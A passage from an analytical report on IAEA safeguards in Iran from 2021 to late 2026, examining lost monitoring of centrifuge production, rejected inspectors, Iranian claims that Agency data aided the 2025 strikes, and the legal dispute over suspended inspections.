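centrifuges unaccounted for = rotors made − centrifuges installed − rotors in storage − rotors broken

Inspectors could still count the centrifuges installed at declared plants, and before the June 2025 attacks there were more than 20,000 in 125 full-sized cascades. But they had no verified figure for how many rotors Iran had made since February 2021 or how many it had in storage. Without those figures, even a perfect count at Natanz and Fordow cannot show whether Iran has more centrifuges elsewhere.

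A hidden enrichment plant needs both uranium and centrifuges. A state with a large stock of highly enriched uranium needs fewer centrifuges to reach weapons grade, because most of the enrichment is already done. The 170 or so centrifuges reportedly made at Karaj in a few months would fill about one cascade like the one at Fordow. They may well have gone there, as Grossi thought likely, but he had to infer this from the timing. Earlier, he could have followed the parts from the workshop to the plant.

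After a joint statement in March 2023, the Agency installed some cameras again that May, at workshops in Isfahan that made rotor tubes and bellows, but the IAEA (2023) reported that Iran did not give it access to the recordings. No camera had recorded this work for the Agency since June 2022, so the Agency would have no footage of those eleven months even if Iran released every recording it held.

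Some of the recordings may no longer exist. In June 2022 inspectors stored the first cameras they removed, with their data, under seal at the Tehran Research Centre and two workshops in Isfahan. Three years later, attackers hit a building at the research centre and a centrifuge workshop in Isfahan, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). The IAEA concluded there that it could not restore its knowledge of Iran's production and stock of centrifuges, rotors and bellows. It had also lost track of heavy water and of uranium ore concentrate, which Iran makes into uranium gas. In June 2026 the IAEA still could not give any information on how many centrifuges Iran had.

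### The inspectors Iran rejected in 2023

Iran and the Agency also argued about the inspectors. In September 2021 diplomats said that Iranian officials had subjected female inspectors to inappropriate searches, and the Agency called the incidents "unacceptable". On 16 September 2023 Iran withdrew the designations of several experienced inspectors, having withdrawn another inspector's shortly before. Together, these inspectors made up about a third of the core group of the Agency's most experienced inspectors for Iran, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran withdraws further IAEA inspector designations*.

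Grossi said the inspectors Iran rejected had "unique knowledge in enrichment technology" (IAEA (2023)). He condemned the decision as "disproportionate and unprecedented". Iran had asked the Agency to withdraw 38 inspectors in 2007, so "unprecedented" describes the choice of inspectors better than the number.

Iran's foreign ministry said it was retaliating for "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA blasts Iran over latest inspector exclusion* (2023). Its spokesman, Nasser Kanaani, accused the four governments of misusing the Agency for their own ends, according to Press TV's *US, E3 misused IAEA to achieve own political objectives* (2023). Iran did not accuse the inspectors of leaking anything in either statement. It was punishing them for what governments had done, and its safeguards agreement did not require a stronger justification.

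Grossi accepted that states may refuse inspectors, but he told the Board in November that Iran had used this right in a way "contrary to the cooperation that is required", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate*. The Agency could send other inspectors. It still had 122 designated for Iran in September 2025, and Iran rejected two more that year.

New inspectors can measure uranium and check seals, but experience matters more when a plant changes. In July 2021, for example, the Agency examined plans for new piping on two cascades at Fordow and recognised that it would let Iran switch the cascades more easily between making 5% and 20% enriched uranium. An inspector who knew less about enrichment could have missed this.

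## The charges around the strikes of June 2025

Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, the day after the Board of Governors found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement. In the days before, Iranian news agencies had accused Grossi of taking orders from Israel. After the strikes, Iranian officials also claimed that Agency staff had supplied scientists' addresses, that inspectors had worn hidden chips, and that the first plant hit was one that only the Agency knew about. Most of these charges came without evidence, but the Agency admits that in one case its inspectors took papers they should have left in Iran.

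### From the Agency's report to the attack

- On 31 May the Agency sent the Board a long report on Iran's past nuclear work. It concluded that three of the four undeclared places had belonged to a "structured" programme that ran until the early 2000s. It found no credible sign that Iran still had such a programme.
- On 3 June Iran replied in an 18-page note, which the Agency circulated to all member states as INFCIRC/1297.
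- On 7 June Iran announced that its intelligence ministry had obtained a large collection of secret Israeli documents.
- On 12 June the Board found Iran in non-compliance, the first such finding in almost 20 years, according to JNS's *Iranian outlet publishes first batch of documents allegedly stolen from Israel*. Iran told the Agency the same day about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan.
- On 13 June Israel attacked, and the Agency stopped inspecting.
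- On 22 June the United States attacked three nuclear facilities. The attacks ended on 24 June.

In its note of 3 June, which the IAEA circulated, Iran complained about what the IAEA received from Israel but did not accuse the IAEA of sending anything back. It called Israel a "staunch enemy" that was assassinating Iranian scientists, and argued that an impartial assessment could not rest on such a source. To show how much it cooperated, Iran also cited the IAEA's count of 144 checks of plant designs and 1,260 inspector-days in 2024. Those figures also show how much foreign inspectors had seen of Iran's plants shortly before the attack, but Iran did not make that point at the time.

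After the war, Iran accused the Agency of giving Israel a justification. The timing supports this to some extent, since the bombing started the morning after the vote. But nobody prepares an air campaign of that size overnight, so the vote could have affected only the date or the excuse. The charge is also political and does not involve inspection data.

Iran also resented the Agency's response. Eslami wrote to Grossi that his delayed reaction, which did not condemn Israel, could be considered "a kind of consent". On the day of the attack, Grossi had said in *Director General Grossi's Statement to UNSC on Situation in Iran* that nuclear facilities "must never be attacked". He quoted a resolution of the Agency's members that calls such attacks a violation of the UN Charter, but he did not condemn Israel.

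### The Israeli documents

The Fars news agency made the most serious claim about the documents on 10 June. It cited an Iranian intelligence source who said the documents showed that the Agency had secretly passed Iran's confidential letters to Israeli intelligence. The source also said the Agency had given Israel the names of scientists who were later killed, according to TASS's *IAEA cooperated with Israel against Iran*. If true, this would be disclosure by an insider, and a confidential Iranian letter found in an Israeli file would be good evidence of it.

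Iranian media began publishing the documents two days later, and the press accounts of that release describe no such letter. The main item was a letter to Grossi from Merav Zafary-Odiz, then Israel's ambassador to the Agency. She asked for an "immediate meeting" on 10 May 2016, according to Shafaq News' *IAEA director-Israel collaboration* (2025). Tasnim, which is close to the Revolutionary Guards, said the documents showed that Grossi had "fully implemented" Israel's orders. But Grossi did not become Director General until December 2019. In 2016 he was Argentina's ambassador to the Agency, and neither he nor Zafary-Odiz had any authority over inspectors.

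Much of the rest was about a panel discussion planned for November 2020 at the University of Washington. Ynet's *Iran publishes 'sensitive' Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion* describes e-mails about it between Zafary-Odiz and an academic. Zafary-Odiz wrote that she was uncomfortable about sitting beside someone who would discuss Israel's nuclear programme while she, as an official, ignored it. The Jerusalem Post reported that other documents were public records of Grossi's visits to Israel or messages arranging routine consultations, and pointed out that he also visits Tehran.

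No independent expert is known to have authenticated the collection. Amir Rashidi, a digital security specialist at the Miaan Group, a human rights organisation that works on Iran, found several reasons to doubt it. The documents appeared as screenshots, which lack the metadata that would help date them. Some page numbers were in Persian-Arabic script. The e-mails came from a university account, and Iranian hackers had broken into academic accounts before, as Iran International's *Iranian media says alleged document trove points to Israel-IAEA collusion* (2025) reported.

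Some of the material may still be real. The Jerusalem Post suggested that Zafary-Odiz's personal e-mails had been hacked, in which case they would be authentic but would not have come from a secret Israeli archive. Grossi said on 9 June that the information Iran had obtained seemed to relate to Soreq, an Israeli nuclear research centre. But even if every page described in these accounts is authentic, none shows the Agency giving Israel information about Iran.

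Iran published more material in September 2025, including what it said were the identities of 189 Israeli experts and personal photographs of Grossi. Ynet's *Iran publishes alleged leak of Israeli nuclear sites, experts and secret files* noted that nobody could independently verify the claims. The intelligence minister, Esmail Khatib, said that Israelis had supplied the material for money or out of hatred for Netanyahu, and that Israel's "defeat" in the June war had made the leak possible. But his ministry had announced its first documents before the war and had described an operation from which all its personnel returned safely. Israelis might have had the photographs because they were friendly with Grossi or because they were spying on him.

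To prove Fars right, Iran would need to produce a letter from Israeli files that the Agency was supposed to keep confidential. Iran says it has such documents but has not shown one, so the charge is unsupported. Just any Iranian letter would not be enough, because Iran often asks the Agency to circulate its letters to every member state, as it did with INFCIRC/1297, and Israel is a member.

### Papers from Fordow and chips in shoes

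The best-documented incident began on 14 May 2025, when inspectors visited the enrichment plant at Fordow. They used pages of the plant's design questionnaire, which they should have returned afterwards to the Agency's working place at the plant. Two inspectors instead took some of the pages to Vienna. The pages described part of the plant's interior.

In a September 2025 report, the IAEA called this an "oversight" that it regretted. It had returned the pages to the Iranian authorities on 26 May and written to Iran the next day to explain. It said the pages contained nothing that compromised the plant's security and that the incident did not breach confidentiality. In a letter of 14 August, Iran said the two inspectors had breached the safeguards agreement, and it withdrew its acceptance of both. The IAEA called that decision unjustified.

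Iran and the Agency could both be right. Iran's agreement lets it keep particularly sensitive design papers in the country, and these pages apparently had that status, since they were meant to stay at Fordow. Taking them to Vienna would then break that rule, even if no outsider ever read them. The Agency was answering a different accusation, that someone had disclosed their contents.

Iran had good reason to be alarmed. Pages describing Fordow, one of its most heavily protected plants, were out of its possession for up to 12 days. On 22 June, less than a month after the pages were returned, American bombs hit the plant at its two ventilation shafts. The Agency says the pages would not have helped anyone plan that attack, but outsiders have no other evidence of this.

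Iran had the pages back 18 days before the first Israeli strike, and no evidence shows that either attacker saw them before then. The way they went missing also looks more like carelessness than spying. A spy would have photographed the pages and left the originals at the plant to avoid notice, and the Agency told Iran what had happened before the strikes. The removal of the papers is documented, but a leak from them to an attacker is only plausible.

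Iran formally objected 11 weeks after the Agency's letter, when the war was over. An administrative mistake at Fordow must have seemed more sinister by then. Iran was also negotiating new inspection terms that month, so the objection may have been partly a bargaining move.

Mahmoud Nabavian, the deputy head of the Iranian parliament's national security committee, told Fars on 14 July that Iran had found "suspicious spying chips" in the shoes of inspectors visiting nuclear sites, according to the Saudi newspaper Okaz (2025). He said Iran had evidence for its accusations of spying, but in Okaz's account he named no inspector, site or date and did not say what the chips could do.

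The claim about chips hidden in shoes is unsupported. As the Fordow case shows, when Iran has a specific complaint about an inspector, it writes to the Agency, cites the agreement and rejects the person. The Agency's September report describes that exchange over the papers but mentions no chips. A device hidden in a shoe would have been a far stronger reason to reject an inspector than a few misplaced pages, and Iran could have shown it to the Board.

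In the same interview, Nabavian used the word "spying" loosely. He asked Grossi why the Agency listened to Israel and said this was why Iran called it spying. That is the old complaint about intelligence reaching the Agency. His claim that newspapers published confidential information before the Agency had discussed it is better supported. Journalists still get the reports early. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) and Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) both quoted from a confidential report on Iran on 13 November 2026, the day the Agency sent it to its members.

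### The scientists' addresses

Israel killed more nuclear scientists in June 2025 than in all the earlier attacks combined, but the sources disagree on how many. Israel's military named 11, which is probably too low because the list includes only people it chose to name. Media reports identified several more, bringing the total to almost 20, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War*. Hassan Mohseni Fard, Iran's consul general in India, said 16 were killed. One of the dead was Abbasi-Davani, who had survived the bomb on his car in 2010.

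According to Singh (2025), in *Iran Slams IAEA For Role In Nuke Scientists' Deaths*, Fard told journalists in July that Agency personnel had made the killings possible by systematically leaking information, including addresses. His charge goes further than the one reported by Fars, which mentioned names. In Singh's account, Fard did not say which employee had leaked an address or whose address it was.

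Israel needed the scientists' addresses, or equally good information about where to find them. It killed many of them on the first night of the war, and many of their relatives died too, which suggests that it struck people at home. But safeguards do not require Iran to tell the Agency where anyone lives. An inspector who learned a scientist's address by chance could have passed it on, but such leaks would be unlikely to cover 11 people, let alone 20.

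The victims' work makes the charge weaker still. The Institute for Science and International Security says they took part in Iran's nuclear weapons programme or had links to it. Iran denies having had such a programme and did not routinely offer its staff to inspectors. It had refused to let the Agency interview Fakhrizadeh, who ran the programme. Israel, however, had held a large part of the programme's archive since 2018. Papers from 1999 to 2003 would identify people worth watching, but not where they lived in 2025.

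Abbasi-Davani is a different case because he had dealt openly with the Agency as head of Iran's atomic energy organisation. But many other people had also dealt openly with the Agency, and attackers had already found him in Tehran traffic in 2010, before he took that job. The charge that the Agency supplied the scientists' addresses is unsupported.

### The plant that "only" the Agency knew

Eslami made his most specific charge at a conference on international law in Tehran on 16 November 2025. He said that the attackers first struck a plant that made fuel plates for the Tehran Research Reactor, and that information about its location "was held only by the IAEA". Iran International's *Iran says strikes on nuclear sites undermined UN watchdog's credibility* (2025) took the remarks from Iranian media.

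Eslami's order of events is wrong, at least going by what Iran said at the time. When Grossi spoke to the Security Council on 13 June, Iran had confirmed an attack on only one nuclear site, Natanz. Iranian authorities were then telling the IAEA about attacks on other sites, including Isfahan, where the plant that makes fuel plates for the Tehran reactor is located. The IAEA later listed that plant as one of four buildings damaged at Isfahan that day. Eslami may have meant that it was the first building hit at Isfahan, but that claim would be much less striking.

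The fuel plate plant was a declared facility that the Agency had named in public reports for years, so its location was not a secret between Iran and the Agency either. The people who built and ran the plant also knew where it was, as did the organisation that Eslami heads.

Nuclear Engineering International's *Iran condemns IAEA silence on nuclear strikes* reports a narrower version of the charge from the same conference. Eslami pointed to the attack's precision and said it had hit the only laboratory room developed in coordination with the Agency. This is a better argument, because a planner who wanted to hit one room would need a floor plan, and the Agency receives descriptions of a plant's layout. But neither account of the speech identifies the room or explains how he knew the attackers had aimed at it. The damage to four buildings, including the central chemical laboratory, looks more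 like the result of an attack on the whole complex.

The precision of the strikes is weak evidence of a leak. Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, in *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*, overlaid two satellite images of Natanz, one from when Iran was building the underground halls and one from after the American strike. The bomb hole was directly above the enrichment hall. Anyone with the older image could have worked out where to aim without information from a questionnaire or an inspector.

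Grossi had already rejected the general charge in September, when he called the idea that Agency data had enabled the attacks an "absurd narrative". According to Iran International, he said that the Agency does not share confidential inspection information with any state. That statement describes policy and doesn't rule out theft or a disloyal employee. A layout could plausibly have leaked from the Agency's files. Eslami's claim that the information could have come from nowhere else is unsupported, because Iran held it too.

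### What the choice of targets suggests

Iran can point out that the Agency knew about many of the sites the attackers hit. Iran had declared to the Agency all seven damaged facilities known to have contained nuclear material, as well as the unfinished reactor at Khondab. Israel also hit three centrifuge workshops. Agency cameras had once covered the workshop at Isfahan, and in the IAEA's *Update on Developments in Iran (2)* (2025) Grossi said, "We know this facility well."

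But the sites inspected and the sites attacked would overlap even without a leak, because Israel and the United States wanted to stop Iran enriching uranium, and the Agency spends much of its effort in Iran watching enrichment. The differences between the two sets of sites are more informative. Thirteen of Iran's 22 declared facilities escaped damage in June 2025, including the Tehran Research Reactor and the power reactors at Bushehr. The attackers also left alone the tunnels at Pickaxe Mountain near Natanz, where Iran had said publicly in 2020 that it would assemble centrifuges.

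Israel also hit places outside the inspection system, including the headquarters of SPND, a military research organisation, and Sanjarian, a site the Agency had never visited. Sanjarian had belonged to Project AMAD, the weapons programme whose records Israel stole in 2018, and had recently shown signs of new activity, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Post-Attack Assessment of the First 12 Days of Israeli Strikes*. Israel can't have learned the details of Sanjarian from inspectors' visits, so it had other sources for at least some of its targets.

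The new enrichment plant at Isfahan would be an even better test if the attackers aimed at the plant itself, because they must then have had a source other than the Agency. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025 but, according to Albright and colleagues, gave the Agency no details. In November 2026 the Agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, and said it was "increasingly concerned" that Iran would not let it look. Iran wrote in February 2026 that the plant had been "subjected to illegal military attacks".

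But the attackers may have hit the new plant without looking for it. Albright and colleagues place the plant inside a tunnel complex under a mountain at Isfahan, and Reuters reports that diplomats believe the same. Iran built the complex in about 2005 and had declared it to the Agency as a place to keep sensitive material and equipment safe from attack. Parts of it belonged to four declared facilities, which stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60% there, according to the IAEA's report of February 2026. That uranium was reason enough to bomb the tunnels. An attacker who knew nothing about the new plant could have damaged it this way, and could even have used Agency information about the tunnels to do so.

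Iran's letter does not settle whether the plant is in the tunnels. In it, Iran answered the Agency's questions about the plant and the tunnels together and said that both had been attacked, which could be true whether they are in one place or two. A senior diplomat told Reuters that the plant's location was still unknown. If it turns out to be elsewhere at Isfahan, in a building that the Agency did not know about, and the attackers hit that building deliberately, the case for an independent source will be strong. If it is in the tunnels, the attack on it is almost no evidence of where the attackers got their information.

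## Suspended cooperation, July 2025 to December 2026

The Agency stopped inspecting in Iran on 13 June 2025, the first day of the Israeli attacks, with Iran's agreement. By the end of the month it had decided to pull out all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July President Masoud Pezeshkian signed a law suspending cooperation. Inspectors later returned to undamaged sites, but Iran has not let them into any of the bombed ones.

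### The law of 2 July 2025

The law suspends cooperation until the Supreme National Security Council, a group of senior officials chaired by the president, decides that Iran's conditions are met, according to the IAEA's September 2025 report. An Iranian news report, IMNA's *IAEA Confirms Resumption of Nuclear Inspections in Iran*, gives the condition as assured protection for Iran's nuclear facilities. Iran said it suspended cooperation because the Agency had failed to condemn the attacks and because of safety concerns, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). Neither news report mentions leaked inspection data.

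The Agency could do little to meet that condition. It could condemn an attack, but only Israel and the United States could promise not to launch another. Parliament's 2020 law had similarly tied inspection to sanctions relief that the Agency had no power to grant.

It is unclear how much the law was meant to stop. According to IMNA, it halts only cooperation beyond what the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires. But Iran had already dropped the Additional Protocol in February 2021, so such a law would have changed very little. In practice, Iran also applied the law to ordinary inspections. On 11 November 2025, Iran wrote that any cooperation depended on the council's decision, as the IAEA reported the next day.

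Iran had also become secretive about its uranium. On the day the attacks began, Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi wrote to Grossi that Iran would "adopt special measures to protect our nuclear equipment and materials". Grossi replied the same day that Iran must declare any nuclear material it moved out of an inspected plant. Iran has not since said what happened to its highly enriched uranium.

### Iran's draft and the Cairo agreement

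An Agency team went to Tehran on 11 August 2025 to discuss how inspections could restart. Three days later Iran sent a draft of "a new Arrangement" and rejected the two inspectors who had taken the Fordow papers to Vienna. Grossi answered the draft within a day, and on 9 September he and Araghchi signed an agreement in Cairo.

| | Iran's draft, 14 August | Grossi's reply, 15 August | Cairo agreement, 9 September |
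|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to undamaged sites | The Agency requests each inspection "on a case by case basis" | The Agency gives advance notice, as before | The Agency gives advance notice, as before |
| Report on damaged sites | Up to one month after the arrangement is final | Special reports on enriched uranium, and updated design information | "At the earliest possible time" |
| Visits to damaged sites | Iran and the Agency negotiate terms after the report | The Agency is ready to discuss terms | Procedures cover all declared sites, with a technical review of how to inspect each one |

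The most important difference, in the first row, was that Iran's draft would have changed the Agency's advance notice into a request, which Iran could presumably refuse. A government that expected more bombing had a reason to want the power to keep foreigners away from a sensitive building during a dangerous week. It could also have used the delay to move something.

Grossi got what he wanted on advance notice, and the Cairo agreement left Iran's legal obligations unchanged. Iran's draft had promised a report on the damaged sites within a month, but the Cairo text set no date for it. On 7 November the Agency was still asking for the report.

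### Inspections at undamaged sites

Thirteen of Iran's declared facilities were undamaged, so inspections started there. Inspectors had already visited the Bushehr nuclear power plant on 27 and 28 August. The day after the Cairo signing, the Agency gave notice of visits to four facilities in Tehran, and the next day it gave notice of seven inspections at Isfahan. At first Iran let inspectors into only one of these places, the Tehran Research Reactor.

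In October the Agency complained that Iran had blocked inspections despite 14 days' notice. Iran then admitted inspectors to all four Tehran facilities and to Bushehr again. Iran counted 11 inspections between late August and 11 November. There had been 493 in all of 2024.

According to the IAEA's report of 27 February 2026, inspectors had by then visited every undamaged facility at least once, except a power plant at Darkhovin that was in the early stages of construction and held no nuclear material. They had visited none of the damaged facilities.

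On 20 November 2025 the Board passed a resolution urging Iran to restore full inspection. Iran wrote to Grossi the same day that it now considered the Cairo agreement to be at an end. The resolution prompted that letter, according to *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025). The *Statement of the Iranian Foreign Ministry on IAEA Board of Governors Resolution* (2025) called the vote "illegal and unjustified" and accused the United States, Britain, France and Germany of using the Agency to put pressure on Iran.

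Iran also had a security argument against this resolution, which requested reports on the locations of Iran's uranium that would also go to the Security Council. If Iran had told the Agency where the uranium was, Washington could have learned it from those reports, without a leak.

Ending the agreement did not reduce the Agency's actual access, because Iran had never delivered the report it promised on the damaged sites. Inspectors continued to visit undamaged sites. In mid-February 2026 they went to a waste store at Karaj and a small location in Tehran where Iran uses nuclear material.

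### The war of 2026

In January 2026 the Agency warned Iran that without reports and access it could not conclude that all declared nuclear material remained in peaceful use. Iran replied on 2 February that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal inspection "legally untenable and materially impracticable". It added that removing the threats would make more cooperation possible. Grossi answered the next day that Iran could not make its cooperation depend on the end of "perceived threats".

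Grossi attended indirect talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva on 17 and 26 February, and technical talks were due to follow in Vienna the next week. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked, and the Agency again stopped inspecting.

The strikes hit nuclear sites again. Satellite images showed damage to the entrance buildings of the underground enrichment plant at Natanz and severe damage to the heavy water plant at Khondab. Iran reported attacks on the Bushehr site on three days in March and again on 27 April. The IAEA found a damaged structure about 350 metres from the reactor. Even so, inspectors were back at Bushehr from 1 to 3 June.

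A week later, on 10 June, the Board passed another resolution. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) says the Board found Iran in non-compliance that month for keeping inspectors out of the bombed facilities and not updating its reports on nuclear material. The June 2025 finding was about uranium at undeclared sites.

Iran's ambassador to the Agency, Reza Najafi, told the Board that a memorandum of understanding followed in Islamabad a week after the vote, but that the United States broke it three weeks later and resumed its attacks (Najafi, 2026, *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*). He argued that "aggression followed diplomacy" once again. Iran had some grounds for saying so, because the February attack came two days after a round of talks.

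On 9 September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time since 2006. Russia and China voted against and can veto any action by the Council, so new penalties are unlikely. The war was escalating again. That week the United States destroyed five Iranian oil tankers and Iran struck American targets in Jordan, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026).

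### The $20 million offer and Iran's letter

On 6 November 2026 the American military command for the Middle East advertised a reward for people who inform on Iran's nuclear programme. Informants could receive as much as $20 million, and the United States might also relocate them. The offer covered facilities, equipment and "associated personnel, such as those in the scientific community", according to Al-Monitor's *US offers $20 mn reward for info on 'Iran's nuclear program'* (2026). The money would come from Rewards for Justice, a State Department programme that has paid for information since 1984. The department did not specify what would earn the full sum.

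The State Department justified the offer by saying that Iran's failure to meet its safeguards obligations had caused the Agency to lose continuity of knowledge about centrifuges and other key components. The United States was in effect offering to pay informants for some of the information that inspectors could no longer collect.

Two days later Iran called the scheme a way of recruiting accomplices, according to Press TV's *‘Recruiting accomplices for crime’* (2026). On 10 November Araghchi wrote to the UN Secretary-General, the president of the Security Council and Grossi, asking them to condemn the "repugnant announcement explicitly and unequivocally", as quoted in AFP's *Iran slams US's 'repugnant' USD 20 million reward for nuclear info* (2026).

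Xinhua described the rest of the letter in a Chinese-language report. Araghchi argued that the reward would encourage espionage and make scientists and technicians targets. He also wrote that the Agency already had Iran's facilities under safeguards, so a public reward for information about them cast doubt on the credibility of the whole system. He asked Grossi to protect the confidentiality and independence of safeguards and to prevent anyone from leaking or misusing the information.

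The Agency mentioned Iran's concern in its confidential report of 13 November, apparently referring to the same letter. According to the Associated Press, Iran had stressed that information on its programme must not be "disclosed, misused or exploited".

In press accounts of this letter, Araghchi asks for a leak to be prevented but does not say that anyone at the Agency has sold or passed on information. His request is not evidence that a leak has happened, and the letter does not support Eslami's much stronger accusation that month that Grossi was "relaying information" to Iran's enemies.

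But the risk is reasonable to raise. The Agency has design information for Iran's plants, and its staff have met many of the people who run them. An inspector with debts might find an offer of $20 million and a new home hard to refuse. An insider could plausibly have disclosed information in response to the offer, though nobody has shown that this happened. Iran had more reason to worry about its own employees. It has given the Agency no information about the bombed sites since the strikes of June 2025, so an Iranian engineer who knew where the uranium was could sell information that the Agency did not have.

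The offer is also weak evidence that Washington lacked information it wanted. A government getting everything from a source inside the Agency would have less need to advertise, but intelligence services like to have more than one source, and a public bounty can also be meant to make Iranian officials distrust one another.

### The November 2026 Board meeting

Iran told the Agency early that month that talks on resuming inspections could not proceed because of "persistent, explicit, and public threats" by President Trump to attack its nuclear facilities again. Iran also affirmed its "firm commitment" to resume full inspection when conditions allowed. The Agency proposed "technical and gradual measures" to bring inspectors back and said it could restart at short notice.

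The Board discussed this on 19 November. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said there was "no current technical reason" to keep inspectors out of the damaged sites (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Najafi replied that blaming Iran would reverse cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

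Both sides had a point. Iran controlled the entrances and could open them. But one of the four governments demanding entry had bombed the sites, was still at war with Iran, and had just offered a reward for information about the sites.

### Can Iran lawfully keep inspectors out?

The Agency holds that Iran cannot legally suspend the safeguards agreement "under any circumstances". The agreement remains in force as long as Iran belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Article 3 of the agreement requires Iran to cooperate. Iran must also report "without delay" on the damaged facilities and the material in them. In October 2026 Grossi told the Security Council that access was "Iran's legal obligation", according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

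Najafi set out Iran's case in his speech of 9 September, arguing that no treaty operates "in a legal vacuum". He cited Article 61 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which covers obligations that have become impossible to perform, and Article 62, which covers a fundamental change of circumstances.

Both articles are hard to satisfy. Article 61 applies only if something indispensable to carrying out the treaty has disappeared or been destroyed, and if the problem is temporary, a state can only suspend the treaty until it passes. The attacks destroyed equipment that inspectors had been checking, but safeguards deal mainly with nuclear material, and no one has shown that the uranium is gone.

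Article 62 applies only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. Iran can argue that when it accepted inspection in 1974, it did not expect a permanent member of the Security Council to bomb the inspected plants. The Agency could reply that Iran's duties are the same as before, though more dangerous to carry out. Courts have been reluctant to accept this plea. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's attempt to use it to get out of a dam project on the Danube, and said that such pleas should succeed only in exceptional cases.

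Najafi also said that Iran had "neither stopped nor suspended" its obligations and was unable to perform them. This is hard to reconcile with the law of July 2025, which explicitly suspended cooperation, and with the two articles he cited, which are grounds for ending or suspending a treaty. His claim that access was "materially impossible" is closer to force majeure, a separate defence that can excuse a state from a duty while the treaty stays in force. It requires an event beyond the state's control that makes performance impossible, not just dangerous or difficult.

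Iran has a stronger case for refusing visits than for withholding a written report. A visit to a bombed enrichment plant could expose inspectors to another attack, and the Agency itself has twice stopped work in Iran because of attacks. Najafi stressed this danger, and it does make "under any circumstances" sound too absolute. But writing a report doesn't carry that risk. In its August 2025 draft, Iran offered to write one within a month, so it evidently considered the task possible. Its better argument for withholding the report is confidentiality, since the contents might help an attacker.

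The two sides also disagree about what counts as proof. Najafi said that a finding of non-compliance requires credible evidence of a breach under Article XII.C of the Agency's Statute, and that no Agency report has ever recorded Iran diverting even "one gram". In its June 2025 resolution, the Board relied in part on Article 19 of Iran's safeguards agreement, under which it can act if the Agency is "not able to verify" that no diversion has happened. That standard requires no evidence of diversion, and it can be met even if a war is part of the reason the Agency cannot verify.

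### The uranium nobody has checked

The Agency estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% on 13 June 2025. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of this, and the Agency estimated the other 8 kg from Iran's declarations and the plants' past operating records. The Agency does not know how much of the uranium is left or where it is, though news reports often give the total as Iran's current stock.

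The Agency uses a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state could make one nuclear bomb, to judge how often such material needs checking. For highly enriched uranium this is 25 kg of U-235. Iran's stock contained about 265 kg of U-235 (60% of 440.9 kg), or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Grossi has said that the stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to build them.

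The Agency aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity within a month, so inspectors should check this uranium monthly. They had missed about 17 checks by the November 2026 Board meeting. Finding the full 440.9 kg in its old containers would largely settle whether any had been diverted. If some were missing, inspectors would have to work out whether bombs had destroyed it, rubble had buried it or someone had taken it away.

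Since the second war began, inspectors have visited only Bushehr, most recently from 12 to 15 September 2026. The reactor there runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5%, so the Agency learns almost nothing from these visits about Iran's enrichment programme. The Agency also no longer knows how many centrifuges Iran has, which makes the missing uranium more worrying.

### Iran's reasons for refusing

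Military threats are the reason Iran has given most consistently for refusing inspections, from its letter of February 2026 to the one in November. A threat does not by itself prevent an inspection, but it could make a visit dangerous for the people present or make the results useful to someone planning the next attack. Iran could also refuse inspections to put pressure on whoever is making the threat. Its letters tend not to distinguish between these reasons.

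The danger is real, but it explains only part of Iran's behaviour. Iran kept inspectors out of the damaged sites for the eight months between the two wars, while letting them into undamaged ones. Some of the damaged buildings may have been unsafe to enter, but that would not explain why Iran also withheld the report. It then admitted inspectors to Bushehr five weeks after reporting an attack there, and again in September, days after the exchange of strikes over the tankers. Access to Bushehr was probably easier to agree on because the plant was running normally and Iran had little to hide there.

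Plenty of evidence suggests that Iran is bargaining. Iran ended the Cairo agreement on the day of a hostile vote. After the referral to the Security Council, Pezeshkian told Fox News that "we are willing to submit ourselves to verification", but only as part of a diplomatic agreement. Iran also wants sanctions lifted and its frozen assets released, and Araghchi has said that nuclear talks will come at a later stage. Access to the uranium is one of the few things Iran can offer in return, and that offer would lose much of its value once inspectors had counted the stock.

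Fear of espionage is much less prominent in Iran's official case than in its officials' speeches. Najafi's speech to the Board on 9 September lists many complaints about the Agency, including biased reporting and political influence, but does not claim that it leaked information to the attackers. He was explaining why inspectors could not return, so this would have been an obvious occasion to present proof of a leak if Iran had any. Confidentiality came up in August 2025 over the Fordow papers and again in November 2026 after the reward offer, both times in Iran's response to a specific event.

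Iran may still have feared disclosure more than its letters suggest. It opened the undamaged sites, whose condition and location were no secret, and closed the ones where an inspection would show what had survived. An attacker would want to know that before deciding whether to bomb again. A government hiding uranium for a weapon would close the same sites, so the pattern of access cannot show which motive mattered more.

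## Why suspicion cuts access even when it is unfounded

A state that expects an attack can have good reason to refuse inspectors even if none of them has ever leaked anything. It only has to think that a leak is possible and that an attacker could use the data. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman built a general theory of arms control on this problem in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019). The world spent $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, and rivals could save much of that by agreeing to limit their weapons and inspecting each other to catch cheats. Coe and Vaynman argue that rivals seldom do so because an inspection thorough enough to prove compliance may also help the inspecting side win a war.

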